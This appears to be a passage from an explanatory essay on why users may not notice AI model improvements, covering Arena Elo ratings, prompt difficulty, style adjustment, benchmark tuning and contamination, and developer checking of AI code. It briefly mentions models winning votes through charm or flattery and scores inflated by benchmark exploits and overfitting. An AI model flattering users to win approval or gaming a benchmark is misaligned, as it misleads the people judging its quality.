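The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared even if few voters saw them side by side. Models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1,400 doesn't describe how much work a model can do.

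Successive models are often close in performance. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, the average model is expected to beat one from 15 months earlier 78% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 220 rating points. If growth was steady, models three months apart differed by about 44 points, and voters would pick the newer one 56% of the time. One person would need to cast roughly 500 votes to detect that difference reliably. So even if the improvement is clear in the pooled votes, individual voters will often prefer the older model's answer.

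Easy prompts reduce a new model's rating lead over an older one. Suppose the new model wins 70% of votes on hard prompts, while on easy prompts both models answer equally well and each wins half. If all the prompts are hard, the new model leads by 147 Elo points. If half are easy, it wins 60% of votes overall and leads by only 70 points.

Style can exaggerate an improvement. In *A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, Thane Ruthenis suggests that people thought an updated GPT-4o felt smarter mainly because OpenAI had given it a better personality. Blind voting removes the influence of a model's name but not of its manner. Arena can adjust for length and formatting by including them in the statistical model:

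log-odds of a win = difference in quality + effect of style

If a new model wins 60% of votes, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.2 of that, the adjusted win rate is about 55%. The adjustment can make the comparison less accurate, because a clear layout helps the reader and a longer answer may contain more information. It also doesn't correct for charm or flattery, which are harder to measure than length.

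### Benchmark tuning and what tests leave out

Sometimes users don't notice an improvement because it helps only with the benchmark. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some extreme cases. One analysis found ways to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task. In another, models outperformed people on questions about X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Even if a benchmark's solutions stay secret, training on similar questions can raise the score dramatically.

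Valentine suspected that cheating explained part of the gap between benchmark scores and his own results. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company works hard to keep test data out of training, but does "hill climb" on well-known benchmarks, repeatedly adjusting a model and keeping whatever raises the score. The employee thought this had led to some overfitting at Google and elsewhere, especially to Arena's votes. Another commenter noted that the search company Kagi, which keeps its test questions private, ranked models much as public benchmarks did. So leaked answers probably don't explain most of the progress, though tuning could still make it look larger or more general than it is.

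Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of short programming problems. Its score on a benchmark of similar problems rises from 50% to 80%, which quadruples its odds of success. On a user's untidy old program, its success rate rises only from 50% to 55%, which increases the odds by about a fifth. The benchmark result and the user's impression that little has changed are both accurate. A user who solves short programming problems for a living would benefit from the full improvement.

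Practitioners also notice things that tests omit, as the maintainers did when they rejected code that had passed. They have to judge whether code will be easy to change next year and whether it was worth writing. In a 2025 talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Joel Becker of METR suggested that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking. He had not measured this threshold. If he is right, developers would have just as much to check after an improvement from 50% to 80%, but less to repair.

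Many developers don't wait for that level of reliability. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), Sonar found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this result. Developers who skip the checks would feel faster immediately but might not discover the mistakes until much later.

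Becker also described the time developers lose when they lack context on work the AI has done. Suppose a job has two parts that each take an hour by hand, and the AI can do only the first, in ten minutes. If the developer then needs 50 minutes to understand that work before starting the second part, the job still takes two hours. A better model that did the first part in five minutes would save only five minutes. A benchmark that scored the two parts separately would not count the 50 minutes spent understanding the AI's work.

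A company can avoid some of these problems by testing models on a fixed, private set of its own tasks, as ZeroPath did. The answers are less likely to leak, and the company can use its own standard of success. But such a test can understate new models' abilities if the prompts and software were tuned for an old one. A commenter on Valentine's post noted that METR had needed a substantially different scaffold to get good results from OpenAI's reasoning models.
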